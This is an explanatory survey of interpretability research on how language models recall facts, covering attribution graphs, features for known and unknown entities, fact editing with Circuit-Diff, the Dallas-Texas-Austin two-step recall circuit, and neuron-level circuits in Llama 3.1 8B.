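For the first step, the researchers looked at the 50 tokens that the vector at the end of the name promoted most. In the later layers, nearly half of these tokens were related to the subject. Cancelling a run of early MLP layers cut that share by about 88 per cent, while cancelling attention layers cut it by less than 30 per cent.

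They tested how information flows by preventing the last token from attending to particular words over a window of several layers. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60 per cent. Blocking the other words lowered it by 35 to 45 per cent, with the greatest effect in earlier layers. In 68 per cent of the GPT-2 prompts, at least one attention layer's output at the last token promoted the eventual answer above every other word, compared with 31 per cent for MLP layers.

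Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, examined individual attention heads in Pythia-2.8B, using prompts that included "plays the sport of". They split each head's effect on the logits according to the words it came from. They called a head a "subject head" if at least ten times as much of its effect came from the name as from the relation, and a "relation head" if the ratio was reversed. "Mixed heads" drew on both. The MLP layers at the last token raised the logits of many answers of the right type, such as sports, without favouring the correct one.

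The heads were less selective than the third step of the earlier theory suggests. On the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still contributed strongly to "basketball". Relation heads promoted a range of sports regardless of the athlete. The correct answer scored highest because several separate contributions raised it, while each wrong answer received only some of them. Chughtai and colleagues call this pattern additive.

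The Jordan graph fits the additive account well, although it comes from a different model. Its path from "sport" plays much the same role as the relation heads and MLP layers, and its path from the name plays the role of the subject heads. The graph also shows interpretable features between the words and the answer, and a negative effect on "football". It can't show whether the relation also acts as a query, because a query works through the attention pattern. Chughtai and colleagues note that some subject heads depend on the relation in this way.

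### Known and unknown names

With an invented name, a model has to guess or decline to answer. Given the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Pickleball". When a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, it apologises and says it cannot find a record of him. Lindsey and colleagues point out that training on ordinary text naturally leads a model to guess, and that later training discourages guessing when the model acts as an assistant.

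In the trace of the first token of the apology, features related to sport pushed the model towards naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features had a stronger effect. In other texts, this group is active where an assistant questions the premise of a request or lacks the information to answer it. Here it received direct input from features that are active in user–assistant conversations in general, which suggests that the "can't answer" features are on by default. Features for unfamiliar names activated them further.

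When the user asks about Michael Jordan instead, features related to him activate "known answer" and "known entity" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features. The path to "Basketball" then meets less opposition. Several interventions supported this account:

- Activating the "known answer" features on the Batkin question made the model name a seemingly random sport, and in one case chess.
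- Suppressing them on the Jordan question sometimes produced answers such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

But activating the "unfamiliar name" features on the Jordan question did not make the model decline. The other interventions needed changes much larger than the features' normal activations. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

The same features help explain an error. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he did not write. Some of the "known answer" and "known entity" features were weakly active, probably because his name was familiar. Suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. When asked about a less famous researcher, Josh Batson, the model had no active "known answer" features and responded that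 it didn't know. A feature that responds to a familiar name can therefore switch off the "can't answer" features even when the model lacks the fact requested.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had already found similar features in the open Gemma 2 models. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, they used sparse autoencoders to study how the models handle the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model gave at least two correct facts about it, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. One feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and the song "Yellow Submarine", and another on "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine". When they strengthened the second feature in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, the model declined to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the first feature reduced refusals only slightly. The effects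 were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter version.

Not all models decline by default. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B attempts an answer unless something triggers a refusal. All 147 refusals in that study concerned events after the model's training data ended. A search of 32,768 features found one that promoted the opening words of a refusal, but none that marked an invented answer. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), which tested models on names of varying fame, found that some often declined on obscure names, while others always produced a confident biography. The circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku may therefore reflect how Anthropic trained that model more than how language models work in general.

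### Causes that work by suppression

Attribution graphs leave out inactive features, so they miss part of the effect of a familiar name. The invented figures below show the inputs to one "can't answer" feature on the two questions. The feature becomes active if its pre-activation is above 1.

| Input | Batkin | Jordan |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation format | 6 | 6 |
| "Unfamiliar name" feature | 2 | 0 |
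| "Known answer" feature | 0 | −9 |
| Total (pre-activation) | 8 | −3 |
| Activation | 8 | 0 |

The Jordan graph leaves out the inactive "can't answer" feature and its input of −9. If the "known answer" feature affects the prediction only by suppressing "can't answer", it has no path to the output in the graph, so pruning removes it too. The finished graph then contains Jordan, sport and basketball, but doesn't show why the model answered instead of declining.

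Tracing the difference between the logits for "Basketball" and the "I" of "I apologize" does not help, because every edge from an inactive feature has zero weight, even if activating the feature would have changed the answer.

The "can't answer" feature is active on the Batkin question, so a researcher who compares the two questions knows to add it to the Jordan graph and trace its inputs. In the table, the total falls by 11 from Batkin to Jordan. The "known answer" feature accounts for 9 of this, and the loss of the "unfamiliar name" input accounts for the other 2. The conversation format is the same in both questions, so the comparison doesn't show its effect, although the "can't answer" feature would not be on by default without it.

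The method depends on choosing a suitable pair of prompts. It misses any feature that is off for both names, and if the prompts' wording differs beyond the name, some of the differences in active features will be unrelated to familiarity.

A name can also affect recall by changing attention, and comparing active features would not explain this effect. Ferrando and colleagues found that the attention heads that retrieve facts in Gemma 2 attend more strongly to known names than to unknown ones. Strengthening the "unknown" feature at the end of a known name reduced this attention, and strengthening the "known" feature increased it. In an attribution graph with frozen attention patterns, less information would arrive from an unknown name, but no edge would show that the "unknown" feature caused the reduction.

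### Editing a fact and comparing the graphs

A researcher can also keep the prompt the same and change the model. Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, describe a method, published in September 2026, that edits one fact in Gemma-2-2B and compares the attribution graphs before and after. In their main example, they change the location of the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome. The method has five steps:

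1. Use MEMIT, an existing technique for editing facts, to make small changes to the weights of MLP layers 3 to 10.
2. Draw a graph for the same prompt in the original and edited models, using the same cross-layer transcoder for both. Trace the first from "Paris" and the second from "Rome".
3. Find the features that appeared or disappeared.
4. Optionally, filter out small changes. The cut-off comes from prompts about other subjects with the original answer, such as other places in Paris, which the edit should leave alone.
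5. Rank the remaining features by |δ| · |ΔI|.

Here ΔI is the change in a feature's influence, and δ is the change in its activation divided by the larger of its two activations. So δ is 1 for a feature that appears and −1 for one that disappears.

For the Eiffel Tower, the highest-ranked feature that disappeared promotes French words and is active on phrases such as "Grand Palais at Paris". The highest-ranked feature that appeared is active on places in Italy. Lower-ranked features include one for the French Revolution among those that disappeared, and ones for Caesar, Romulus and Remus, and rival popes among those that appeared. Friedman and Song take this as a sign that the method finds knowledge associated with each city as well as features for its name.

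Some of the highly ranked features are probably unrelated to either city. One feature with no recognisable meaning ranked near the top for 12 of 25 edits. It was active on the subject's name, in one of the layers that MEMIT changes, so it may be a side effect of the editing method.

In a survey of 500 edits, without the filter, 94.4 per cent of the features in the edited model's graph counted as new, and 27.2 per cent of those in the original graph had disappeared. If these shares describe a typical edit, the edited graph has about 13 times as many features as the original, far more than one changed fact should require. With the filter, the shares fell to 14.0 and 3.2 per cent. The researchers had not systematically tuned the cut-off, so the length of the final list depends partly on the value they chose.

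To check that the selected features affect the answer, Friedman and Song changed them in the unedited model. They strengthened features that had appeared, to see whether this would raise the new answer, and suppressed features that had disappeared, to see whether this would lower the old one. For comparison, they did the same with equally many features chosen by influence alone. These are the results for the top 5 per cent of features, over 24 edits:

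| Test | Change in logit, Circuit-Diff | Change in logit, influence alone |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the new answer, no filter | +9.98 | +5.90 |
| Raise the new answer, filtered | +8.16 | +4.94 |
| Lower the old answer, no filter | −42.4 | −41.3 |
| Lower the old answer, filtered | −24.8 | −35.3 |

Circuit-Diff was better than the influence ranking at finding features that support the new answer. Without the filter, it did better on 9 to 11 of 12 edits, depending on how many features the researchers changed. For the old answer it had no clear advantage, and with the filter it did worse. An ordinary graph of the unedited model already provides the influence ranking for the old answer, so editing a fact gains little there.

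Both methods did much better than choosing features at random. When the researchers changed one feature at a time, on eight edits, the effects were small and the influence ranking usually did better. All these figures are generous because they use the best of several strengths and layer ranges for each set of features. Lowering a logit by 40 is far more than is needed to displace an answer, so the test for the old answer may be weak evidence about how the model normally works.

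The edit also makes the second graph less reliable, because the transcoder was trained to imitate the unedited model. In 20 trials, the replacement score on the edited prompts fell by a median of about 0.3, while completeness fell by only about 0.06. Neither changed much on prompts about other subjects. For the Eiffel Tower, the replacement score after the edit was 0.49, so about half of the influence on "Rome" came from error nodes instead of the words of the prompt. Some features that carry the new fact may be missing from the graph. Training the transcoder further on the edited model hardly improved the score, though this training used only about 180,000 tokens.

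### Retrieving a fact and storing it

Circuit-Diff changes weights, but it doesn't necessarily show where a model stores a fact. In the Eiffel Tower example, the features that disappeared were concentrated at the last token in layers 15 to 25, where the model was preparing to write "Paris". Many of the features that appeared were at the end of the tower's name in layers 7 to 10. MEMIT makes its changes at that position and in those layers, so their location shows where MEMIT inserted the new fact, and the original model may have stored "Paris" elsewhere.

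Friedman and Song used causal tracing to help choose which layers to edit. This technique adds noise to the subject's name, then restores the model's original activations a few at a time to find which ones bring back the right answer. Bau Lab's *Factual Association*, an introduction to this research, describes evidence that an edit can succeed somewhere other than the location causal tracing identifies. A successful edit therefore doesn't prove that the fact was stored in the weights that changed. Friedman and Song warn that a localisation "can be wrong and still look convincing".

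The Jordan graph shows that, on a single prompt, information about basketball reaches the last token from the name, but not which of the model's weights link Jordan to basketball. That link may not have a single location. Geva and colleagues found that enrichment was spread over many early MLP layers, and that attention heads store some associations in their own weights. In about 30 per cent of the cases where a GPT-2 attention layer extracted the answer, the weights of at least one head linked the subject to that answer. Circuit tracing leaves the attention weights in place but has no features for them, so an association stored there would appear only as part of an edge.

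## Two-step recall: Dallas, Texas, Austin

The word "Texas" appears in neither the prompt, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", nor the answer, "Austin", so any Texas features in the graph represent information added by the model.

### The circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues grouped the main features of the graph into supernodes and found these paths between them:

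- "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features.
- "Capital" features activate "say a capital" features.
- "Texas" and "say a capital" both activate "say Austin" features, which raise the logit for "Austin".
- A direct edge also runs from "Dallas" to "say Austin", with no Texas feature in between.

The first two paths run in parallel and join at "say Austin". Texas features alone would favour many Texan words, and "say a capital" alone would favour many capitals, but Austin fits both. The Michael Jordan graph combined two clues in much the same way. There, Jordan's name led straight to basketball, but here the model has to work out one of the clues, Texas, from Dallas.

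The direct edge from Dallas to Austin may be a shortcut, since text about Texas often mentions the two cities together and a model could link them without using the state. But the edge is only weak evidence of memorisation, because the graph comes from a cross-layer transcoder, which tends to leave out intermediate steps. That tendency also makes the Texas features more convincing, because they appeared despite it.

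### Suppressing one part at a time

To test the graph, the researchers set each supernode to a negative multiple of its normal activation in the original model. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unaffected. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. These results would be expected if "Dallas" and "capital" affect "say Austin" through separate paths.

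The model's answers also changed in sensible ways. With "Dallas" suppressed, it named other state capitals, so it still had information about the type of answer but not about the place. Suppressing "say a capital" made it give answers that were not capitals.

Because constrained patching almost guarantees the direct effects, such as the drop in "Texas", Lindsey and colleagues put most weight on the changed answers.

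These experiments can't show how much the shortcut contributes, because suppressing "Dallas" weakens both routes to "Austin". A cleaner test would suppress "Dallas" while holding the Texas features at their normal values. Any remaining drop in the "Austin" logit would then come from routes that bypass those features.

### Replacing Texas with another place

If the answer depends on a Texas step, replacing Texas with another state in that step should produce that state's capital. The researchers first traced the same prompt with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas" and found a matching graph, with California features leading to "say Sacramento". When they then suppressed the Texas features on the original Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

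They did the same with features from other prompts:

| Features activated instead of Texas | Model's answer |
|---|---|
| California | Sacramento |
| Georgia | Atlanta |
| British Columbia | Victoria |
| China | Beijing |
| Byzantine Empire | Constantinople |

The features for places that are not US states needed stronger activation. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that these features fit less naturally into a circuit that the prompt has set up for states.

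The swaps show that the model has an intermediate representation of a place, whether a state or an empire, which the later part of the model can combine with the request for a capital. A memorised sentence about Dallas can't explain an answer like Constantinople, because no ordinary text says that Constantinople is the capital of the state containing Dallas.

They say much less about how far the normal answer depends on it. Imagine two models that each give "Austin" a logit of 7. Model A gets 6 of this through Texas and 1 through the shortcut, and Model B gets 1 through Texas and 6 through the shortcut. In each model, California features at normal strength support "Sacramento" as much as Texas features support "Austin". If all the effects are linear, the experiments come out as follows:

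| Experiment | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| No change | Austin 7 | Austin 7 |
| Texas switched off | Austin 1 | Austin 6 |
| Texas off, California at normal strength | Austin 1, Sacramento 6 | Austin 6, Sacramento 1 |
| Texas at −4 times, California at 10 times | Austin −23, Sacramento 60 | Austin 2, Sacramento 10 |

The strong swap produces "Sacramento" in both models, even though Model B normally relies mostly on the shortcut. Switching Texas off, or swapping at normal strength, distinguishes the two models. The swap strength needed to change the answer is therefore part of the result, along with the change itself.

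### The same prompt in open models

Hanna and colleagues repeated the experiment on Gemma-2-2B with their circuit-tracer library. In their annotated graph, all six Texas features are at the word "Dallas", in layers 4 to 20 of the model's 26. Five "capital" features are at the word "capital", and four features for saying a capital city are at "is", the last token. One of the Texas features, from layer 20, also appears at "is". The model seems to work out the state at the city's name, and attention then carries the result to the last token, where the model makes its prediction.

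For the swap, they multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to 10 times their original values, the strengths in the last row of the invented table. The five most likely next tokens changed like this:

| Before the swap | Probability | After the swap | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | 44.1% | Sacramento | 30.3% |
| not | 7.7% | San | 11.2% |
| the | 5.3% | Austin | 8.7% |
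| Texas | 4.1% | not | 7.7% |
| Fort | 3.6% | the | 4.1% |

The heading on these results gives the prompt as "Fact: The state containing Dallas has its capital in", so the probabilities may be for that version. Either way, "Austin" kept a probability of almost 9 per cent after the researchers very strongly suppressed a group of Texas features. A shortcut from Dallas to Austin could explain this, and so could Texas features left out of the group.

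Patel and colleagues made much gentler changes on their 100 two-step questions, half about US states and half about other countries. They only switched the middle features off or doubled them, so the drop in the correct answer's probability suggests that Gemma does use the middle step at its normal strength. Doubling the features helped even on questions the model had got wrong, where it had found the right state or country but had not used it enough.

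The middle step can also include competing places. For "The capital of the state containing Wilmington is", the graph had groups for Philadelphia and New Jersey, both close to Wilmington, Delaware. Only one question's pruned graph had no features for the middle step. The model may have used a shortcut there, or pruning or the transcoder may have removed the features.

In their large set of state swaps, Birardi and Paulo counted whichever combination of city, state and capital features worked best, which makes the swaps a weaker test of the middle step than they may seem. Changing all three worked best for only 15 per cent of pairs. Which combination worked depended mostly on the target state. Some swaps may therefore have succeeded more because of features for the new capital than because of features for the state. Swaps to Nevada, Maine, New Hampshire, Vermont and Alaska were especially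 difficult, probably because the model rarely gives their capitals much probability to begin with.

Unlike Hanna and colleagues, Birardi and Paulo let the attention patterns change during the swaps, so their successes don't depend on keeping those patterns fixed. In their joint post on work at several laboratories, Lindsey and colleagues describe the graphs from open models as generally sensible, with some uninterpretable components and missing pieces.

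### How often models pass through the middle entity

Researchers tested for silent two-step recall before attribution graphs existed. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) studied three LLaMA-2 models on 45,595 prompts of 52 types. One prompt was "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the middle entity is Stevie Wonder.

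For the first step, they asked whether the description made the model think of Stevie Wonder more than a similar description of someone else did. They took the residual stream vector x at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and calculated

recall(x) = log-probability of "Stevie" when the unembedding matrix is applied to x

They then changed the song to "Thriller" and calculated it again. The first step counted as a success if recall was higher with "Superstition".

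For the second step, they nudged x in the direction that most increases recall:

x(α) = x + α · ∇recall(x)

Researchers checked whether a tiny nudge made the model's predictions more like those for the one-step prompt "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". The nudge should have this effect if the model uses Stevie Wonder to find his mother.

| Test | 7B | 13B | 70B | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First step, changing the song | 71% | 72% | 78% | 50% |
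| First step, changing the relation | 63% | 64% | 76% | 50% |
| Second step | 64% | 65% | 61% | 50% |

These figures are for the best layer. Larger models were better at the first step but not at the second. In the 7B model, both steps succeeded on up to 46 per cent of prompts, against 25 per cent by chance. If the two steps were independent, both would succeed on about 45 per cent of prompts (0.71 × 0.64), so the combined figure adds little information beyond the separate rates.

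Results vary widely between types of question. In the 70B model, 12 of the 52 types met the researchers' threshold for strong evidence, which was success on both steps for more than 64 per cent of prompts. The test records only the direction of each effect, so a success shows that a route through the middle entity exists, but another route may mostly determine the answer. The test also covers only one layer at a time and only the first token of the name, and Yang and colleagues think it may underestimate what the models can do.

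Shortcuts can make models look better at this than they are. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) tried to exclude questions that a model could answer by linking the first entity directly to the answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then succeeded on only 8.4 per cent of eligible questions, and GPT-4o on 7.6 per cent. But the type of middle entity made an enormous difference:

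| Middle entity | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| A country | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| A year | 6.7% | 5.7% |

The intermediate answer in the Dallas prompt is a US state, which is much more like a country than like a year, so the prompt is probably among the easier two-step questions. Its clear Texas step is therefore poor evidence that models handle other pairs of facts the same way.

### Why two known facts can still give a wrong answer

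A model may know both facts and still fail to combine them. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, tested two open models on questions with up to four steps. The table includes only questions for which the model answered every single-step part correctly, and shows how often it still got the full question wrong:

| Steps | GPT-J-6B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 298 of 531 (56%) | 420 of 1,029 (41%) |
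| 3 | 366 of 499 (73%) | 477 of 807 (59%) |
| 4 | 178 of 220 (81%) | 397 of 672 (59%) |

Many two-step failures seem to happen because the model reaches the middle entity too late. Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025), in *Back Attention*, studied prompts such as "Wolfgang Amadeus Mozart's mother's spouse is" in Llama2-7B. The correct answer is Leopold, and the two plausible wrong answers are Maria, Mozart's mother, and Constanze, his wife. They used a method they call logit flow to trace which neurons raised the logits at each layer and word, then checked the pattern by patching activations between runs.

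On 568 prompts of this kind, the model chose the correct person 52.3 per cent of the time and the middle person 42.4 per cent. In the other 5.3 per cent, it confused the relations, for example by choosing Constanze. So in most of its failures, the model completed the first step but gave that result as its answer.

When the model processes "mother", it has no access to the words that follow, so its upper layers prepare to complete "Mozart's mother is" with "Maria". In the failures, the last token draws heavily on this information at around layer 28 of 32, which leaves only a few layers to get from Maria to her husband. Those layers raise the logit for "Leopold", but the information from "mother" raises the logit for "Maria" more.

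The Dallas prompt avoids this problem because "capital" and "state" come before the city. The model can start retrieving the state as soon as it processes "Dallas", and in the Gemma graph the first Texas feature appears in layer 4.

Yu and colleagues tested their timing explanation by adding connections that let lower layers read what higher layers had computed at other positions, which gives the model a second chance to use the middle entity. The connections improved accuracy in four language models on five sets of reasoning questions. This supports the explanation, although extra trained connections might also help for other reasons.

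*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises several other studies in which models also retrieved the correct middle entity but their higher layers often failed to use it. These results fit Patel and colleagues' finding that doubling the middle features helped on questions Gemma had got wrong.

Editing a fact can expose the same problem, because a model may give the new fact when asked directly but not use it in a two-step question. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) looked for the reason by testing GPT-2 Large on 100 two-step questions. It found that important MLP layers included some near the start of the model, where editing methods usually make their changes, and a separate cluster from layer 17 to layer 22. The researchers think this later cluster may help combine the facts. An edit to only the early layers could leave any copy of the old fact in the later ones unchanged.

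Results on longer questions also suggest that models don't always work through the steps in order. Liu and colleagues copied a vector from one layer into a separate prompt and recorded which entity the model then named. On two-step questions, the vector at the subject's name let Llama 3 name the middle entity at layer 4.6 on average, and the vector at the last token let it name the answer at layer 10.1. This order matches a Dallas–Texas–Austin chain. On four-step questions, the final answer appeared at layer 4.2, before the first middle entity at 5.6.

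They propose that early layers recall many loosely related facts at once, including possible final answers, and that later attention layers select among them. An early hint of the answer could then influence the choice before the model has worked through the chain. But a model doesn't necessarily use every entity that a researcher can read from its vectors. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) makes the same distinction. The study trained models on invented chains of facts and found that they looked up the entities layer by layer. It also measured the effect of changing each entity while keeping the others in the chain the same, to check that the models relied on it.

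Attribution graphs differ between right and wrong answers. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) compared graphs of 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers from each of its datasets. Graphs of incorrect answers were shallower and more fragmented, with more of the influence concentrated in a few nodes. The models were given documents containing evidence, so these findings may not apply to recall from memory.

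### Concept swaps in newer models

In July 2026 Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which looks for middle steps in Claude Sonnet 4.5 without a transcoder. Its method gives every word in the vocabulary a direction in the residual stream. The researchers find each direction by measuring how small changes at a given layer affect the model's later output, on average, over a thousand prompts. A strong reading along the direction for "nine" means that the model is primed to output "nine" in a suitable context.

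In one test, the model had to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence. Partway through the word "crookedly", the readings went from "arithmetic" in earlier layers to "nine", the intermediate result, and then to "seven", the answer. The model wrote neither number. When the researchers suppressed these readable directions, the model could still write fluently but struggled with more complex internal reasoning.

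The method can also swap concepts without the large multipliers used in the Texas and California experiment. If an activation contains 3 units of "Soccer" and 0.5 of "Rugby", the basic version of this swap exchanges the two amounts and leaves everything else unchanged. This makes it easier to tell whether the model relies on a concept at its normal strength.

*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) applied concept swaps to models that also take images. One model, shown the Canadian flag and asked to name the administrative division containing that country's capital, normally answered "Ottawa, Ontario". After the researchers changed only its representation of the country, it answered "Athens, Attica", so the change had carried through to both the capital and the division. Across the multi-step questions, changing the country alone could redirect the answer, but changing the capital as well gave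 better control. The extra change should have made little difference if the capital depended entirely on the altered country, so either the first swap was incomplete or some information about the original capital reached the answer by another route.

Models trained from scratch struggle to learn silent two-step reasoning in general. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gave such models seven short sentences: three people's birth years, three statements that someone was born in the same year as one of them, and a question about the year. To answer, a model had to find the matching person and then that person's birth year. Guessing among the three years would be right a third of the time. The ability only began to appear in the largest models, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training, and even these did not reliably beat guessing. Adding 500 tokens of background text to the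 prompt removed most of their advantage.

The results don't conflict, because this task uses facts from the prompt while the Dallas question uses facts from training. But Gemma-2-2B answers the Dallas question correctly with about a quarter as many parameters. It probably helps that its training text often mentioned states together with their cities and capitals, which would strengthen both the two-step path through Texas and any direct link from Dallas to Austin.

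## Tracing the same circuit through neurons

The Texas features in the previous section all came from transcoders, which always leave part of an MLP layer's output unexplained and can memorise inputs that the model itself processes like any other. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead traces circuits through the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. There is no transcoder to train, and the graphs have no error nodes.

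Most researchers had avoided neurons because many neurons respond to unrelated things, and because circuits built from neurons seemed to need far more units than circuits built from sparse autoencoder features. Arora and colleagues mainly addressed the second problem by changing where they read the neurons and how they scored them.

### Reading neurons before the output projection

Llama's MLP layers are gated, which means that they multiply two transformed copies of their input together. For an input vector x they compute

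h = SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x)

MLP(x) = W_down h

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. SiLU(z) is z · σ(z), and σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as z increases. Each entry of h is the activation of one neuron. The neuron multiplies this activation by one fixed vector, its column of W_down, and adds the result to the residual stream.

Earlier comparisons had used the entries of MLP(x), after the multiplication by W_down, while Arora and colleagues used the entries of h, before that multiplication. The non-linear steps act on each entry of h separately, which encourages distinct signals to form in distinct entries. W_down then mixes those signals, so one active neuron slightly changes nearly all of the 4,096 output entries, and a circuit made of output entries needs many of them to capture that neuron's effect. In their tests, circuits made from h were about 100 times smaller.

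An activation in h can also be negative, in which case the neuron writes the opposite of its usual vector. A neuron's two signs, or poles, can have different roles, so the researchers describe them separately.

### The RelP attribution rule

To choose the neurons for a circuit, researchers score how much each one contributes to the answer. A common method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several points between two inputs. Its estimates can be noisy in deep models. Arora and colleagues used ten points, which takes ten backward passes.

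They got better results from RelP, a rule that Jafari and colleagues developed at the same time. It needs one backward pass. The forward pass stays as it is, but the backward pass treats the attention patterns, the normalisation divisors and the σ factor in SiLU as constants. The score of a neuron with activation v is

score = (v(x) − v(x′)) · ∂m/∂v

where x is the prompt, x′ is a contrasting prompt, and m is the quantity to explain, such as the difference between two logits. If there is no contrasting prompt, v(x′) is replaced by 0.

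Freezing σ still leaves one non-linear step, the multiplication of the gate by the other copy of the input. Suppose the gate value is 3, the other value is 2 and σ is 0.5, so the neuron's activation is 3. Multiplying each value by its gradient gives 3 for each, and their total of 6 is twice the real activation. RelP therefore halves the gradient at every such multiplication. Without this "half rule", the contribution of a path through ten MLP layers would be 1,024 times too large.

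Under this rule, the contributions add up exactly to the activation, but splitting the credit equally between the gate value and the other value is a convention. If one earlier neuron supplied the whole gate value and another the whole other value, each would get a credit of 1.5, yet switching off either would remove the full activation of 3. The scores are good for finding candidates, which the researchers then test in the original model.

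To compute the edges between neurons, they also block the gradient at the MLP layers in between, as in a transcoder graph, so that each edge measures the direct effect of one neuron on another.

### Faithfulness and completeness for a whole task

Arora and colleagues evaluated their circuits with two scores from earlier circuit research. Both come from experiments on many prompts, in which the researchers fix some neurons at their average activation and let the rest of the model run:

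faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(none)) / (m(model) − m(none))

completeness = (m(rest) − m(none)) / (m(model) − m(none))

Here m(model) is the average result for the unaltered model, and m(none) is the result with every neuron fixed. The value m(circuit) is the result when only the circuit's neurons vary normally, and m(rest) is the result when only the neurons outside the circuit do.

Suppose the correct verb normally leads the wrong one by 5 logits, and by 1 when every neuron is fixed. If the circuit alone gives a lead of 4.8, its faithfulness is 3.8/4, or 0.95. If the other neurons alone give a lead of 1.4, completeness is 0.4/4, or 0.1. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, since nothing outside it should be able to do the task.

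An attribution graph's completeness score is a different measure. It is calculated without experimenting on the model, and it falls as error nodes supply more of the graph's input, so higher scores are better. A neuron graph has no error nodes, so its score before pruning would be a meaningless 1.

### About 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement

The main test used sentence beginnings that need a singular or plural verb. After "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has", and changing the first noun to "secretary" should reverse the preference. For each of four sentence templates, the researchers chose neurons using 300 pairs of sentences and tested the circuit on 40 new pairs.

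With RelP, about 200 neurons gave near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons, and each counts separately at each token position. The neuron circuits were about as small as circuits of sparse autoencoder features. Results on Gemma 2 2B and 9B were similar. Neurons also did well when the researchers selected them without the contrasting sentences.

These 200 neurons are only part of the mechanism, because the attention heads kept working normally throughout. Describing the circuit also takes far more connections (edges) than neurons. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, the researchers needed about 100,000 edges to exceed 80 per cent faithfulness.

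Many of the neurons had plausible roles. In a larger circuit for the "secretaries" template, middle-layer neurons at the first noun tended to encode whether that noun was plural, and neurons in very late layers at the last word encoded the form of the verb. One neuron responded to plural nouns in several languages. The automatic descriptions sometimes missed such roles. For example, one pole of another neuron responded to plural subjects in English, but its description began "direct references to objects or concepts".

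### The state-capital circuit

Arora and colleagues then tested the chat version of the model on 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They traced the answer back from the sum of the five highest logits and kept every neuron whose score was at least 0.5 per cent of that sum. They removed 12 neurons by hand because they were active on every task and at many positions.

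The Dallas question left 257 neurons. The researchers picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, which match those in the Claude 3.5 Haiku graph:

| Group | Neurons | Layers | Some of their descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | 3 to 20 | "Capital" in English or several languages; Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | 0 to 21 | "State" in English or several languages; statehood |
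| Dallas | 2 | 0 and 5 | Mainly Houston; various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | 6 and 21 | Texas |
| Say a capital | 4 | 17 to 23 | State capitals |
| Say Austin | 3 | 30 and 31 | Words ending in "un" |

The layers are consistent with a route from Dallas through Texas to Austin. But the "Dallas" label fits only loosely, because one of the group's two neurons is mainly about Houston, and the other responds to places across Texas and could almost as easily belong to the Texas group.

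The researchers tested each group of neurons by multiplying its activations by a number between −4 and 4. Every group except "state" could change the model's top answer, and the changes were consistent with the groups' labels. When the researchers suppressed the two Texas neurons, the model named the capitals of other states. Changing the "state" group may have had no such effect because other neurons carry the same information, or because "capital" and "Dallas" are enough to determine the answer.

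These interventions are simpler than those on cross-layer features. A neuron writes to only one layer, so its effect can't be counted twice, and later layers and attention patterns can change in response.

The highest-scoring neuron in "say a capital" is in layer 23, and its description is the word "is" when referring to state capitals. Varying this neuron alone between zero and twice its normal strength switched the top answer from the capital to the state on most of the 50 questions, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". The researchers didn't need the large negative multiples that many transcoder experiments use, so the model probably relies on this neuron in ordinary operation.

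The method also worked on addition. For each possible last digit, the researchers found at least one neuron whose scores reliably separated sums ending in that digit from other sums.

### Why an earlier test favoured transcoders

In 2025 Ameisen and colleagues had also compared neurons with transcoders, and found that both CLTs and PLTs "substantially outperform" neurons on their measures. The two studies asked different questions:

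| | Anthropic's 2025 comparison | The Llama study |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons kept | Those with activations above a cut-off | Those with the highest attribution scores |
| Other neurons | Set to zero | Set to their average |
| Measures | Agreement with the model's predictions, interpretability, graph scores | Difference between two verbs' logits |
| Prompts | Varied passages of ordinary text | Four sentence templates |
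| Alternative units | Transcoders | Sparse autoencoders |

An activation cut-off can keep strongly active neurons that have nothing to do with the answer, like the 12 that Arora and colleagues removed, and discard weakly active ones that matter a great deal. A positive cut-off also discards every negative activation. This would delete more than half of the Texas circuit, because 13 of its 23 neurons have their labelled role when their activation is negative. Whether this affected Anthropic's result depends on whether its 18-layer model has neurons of the same kind.

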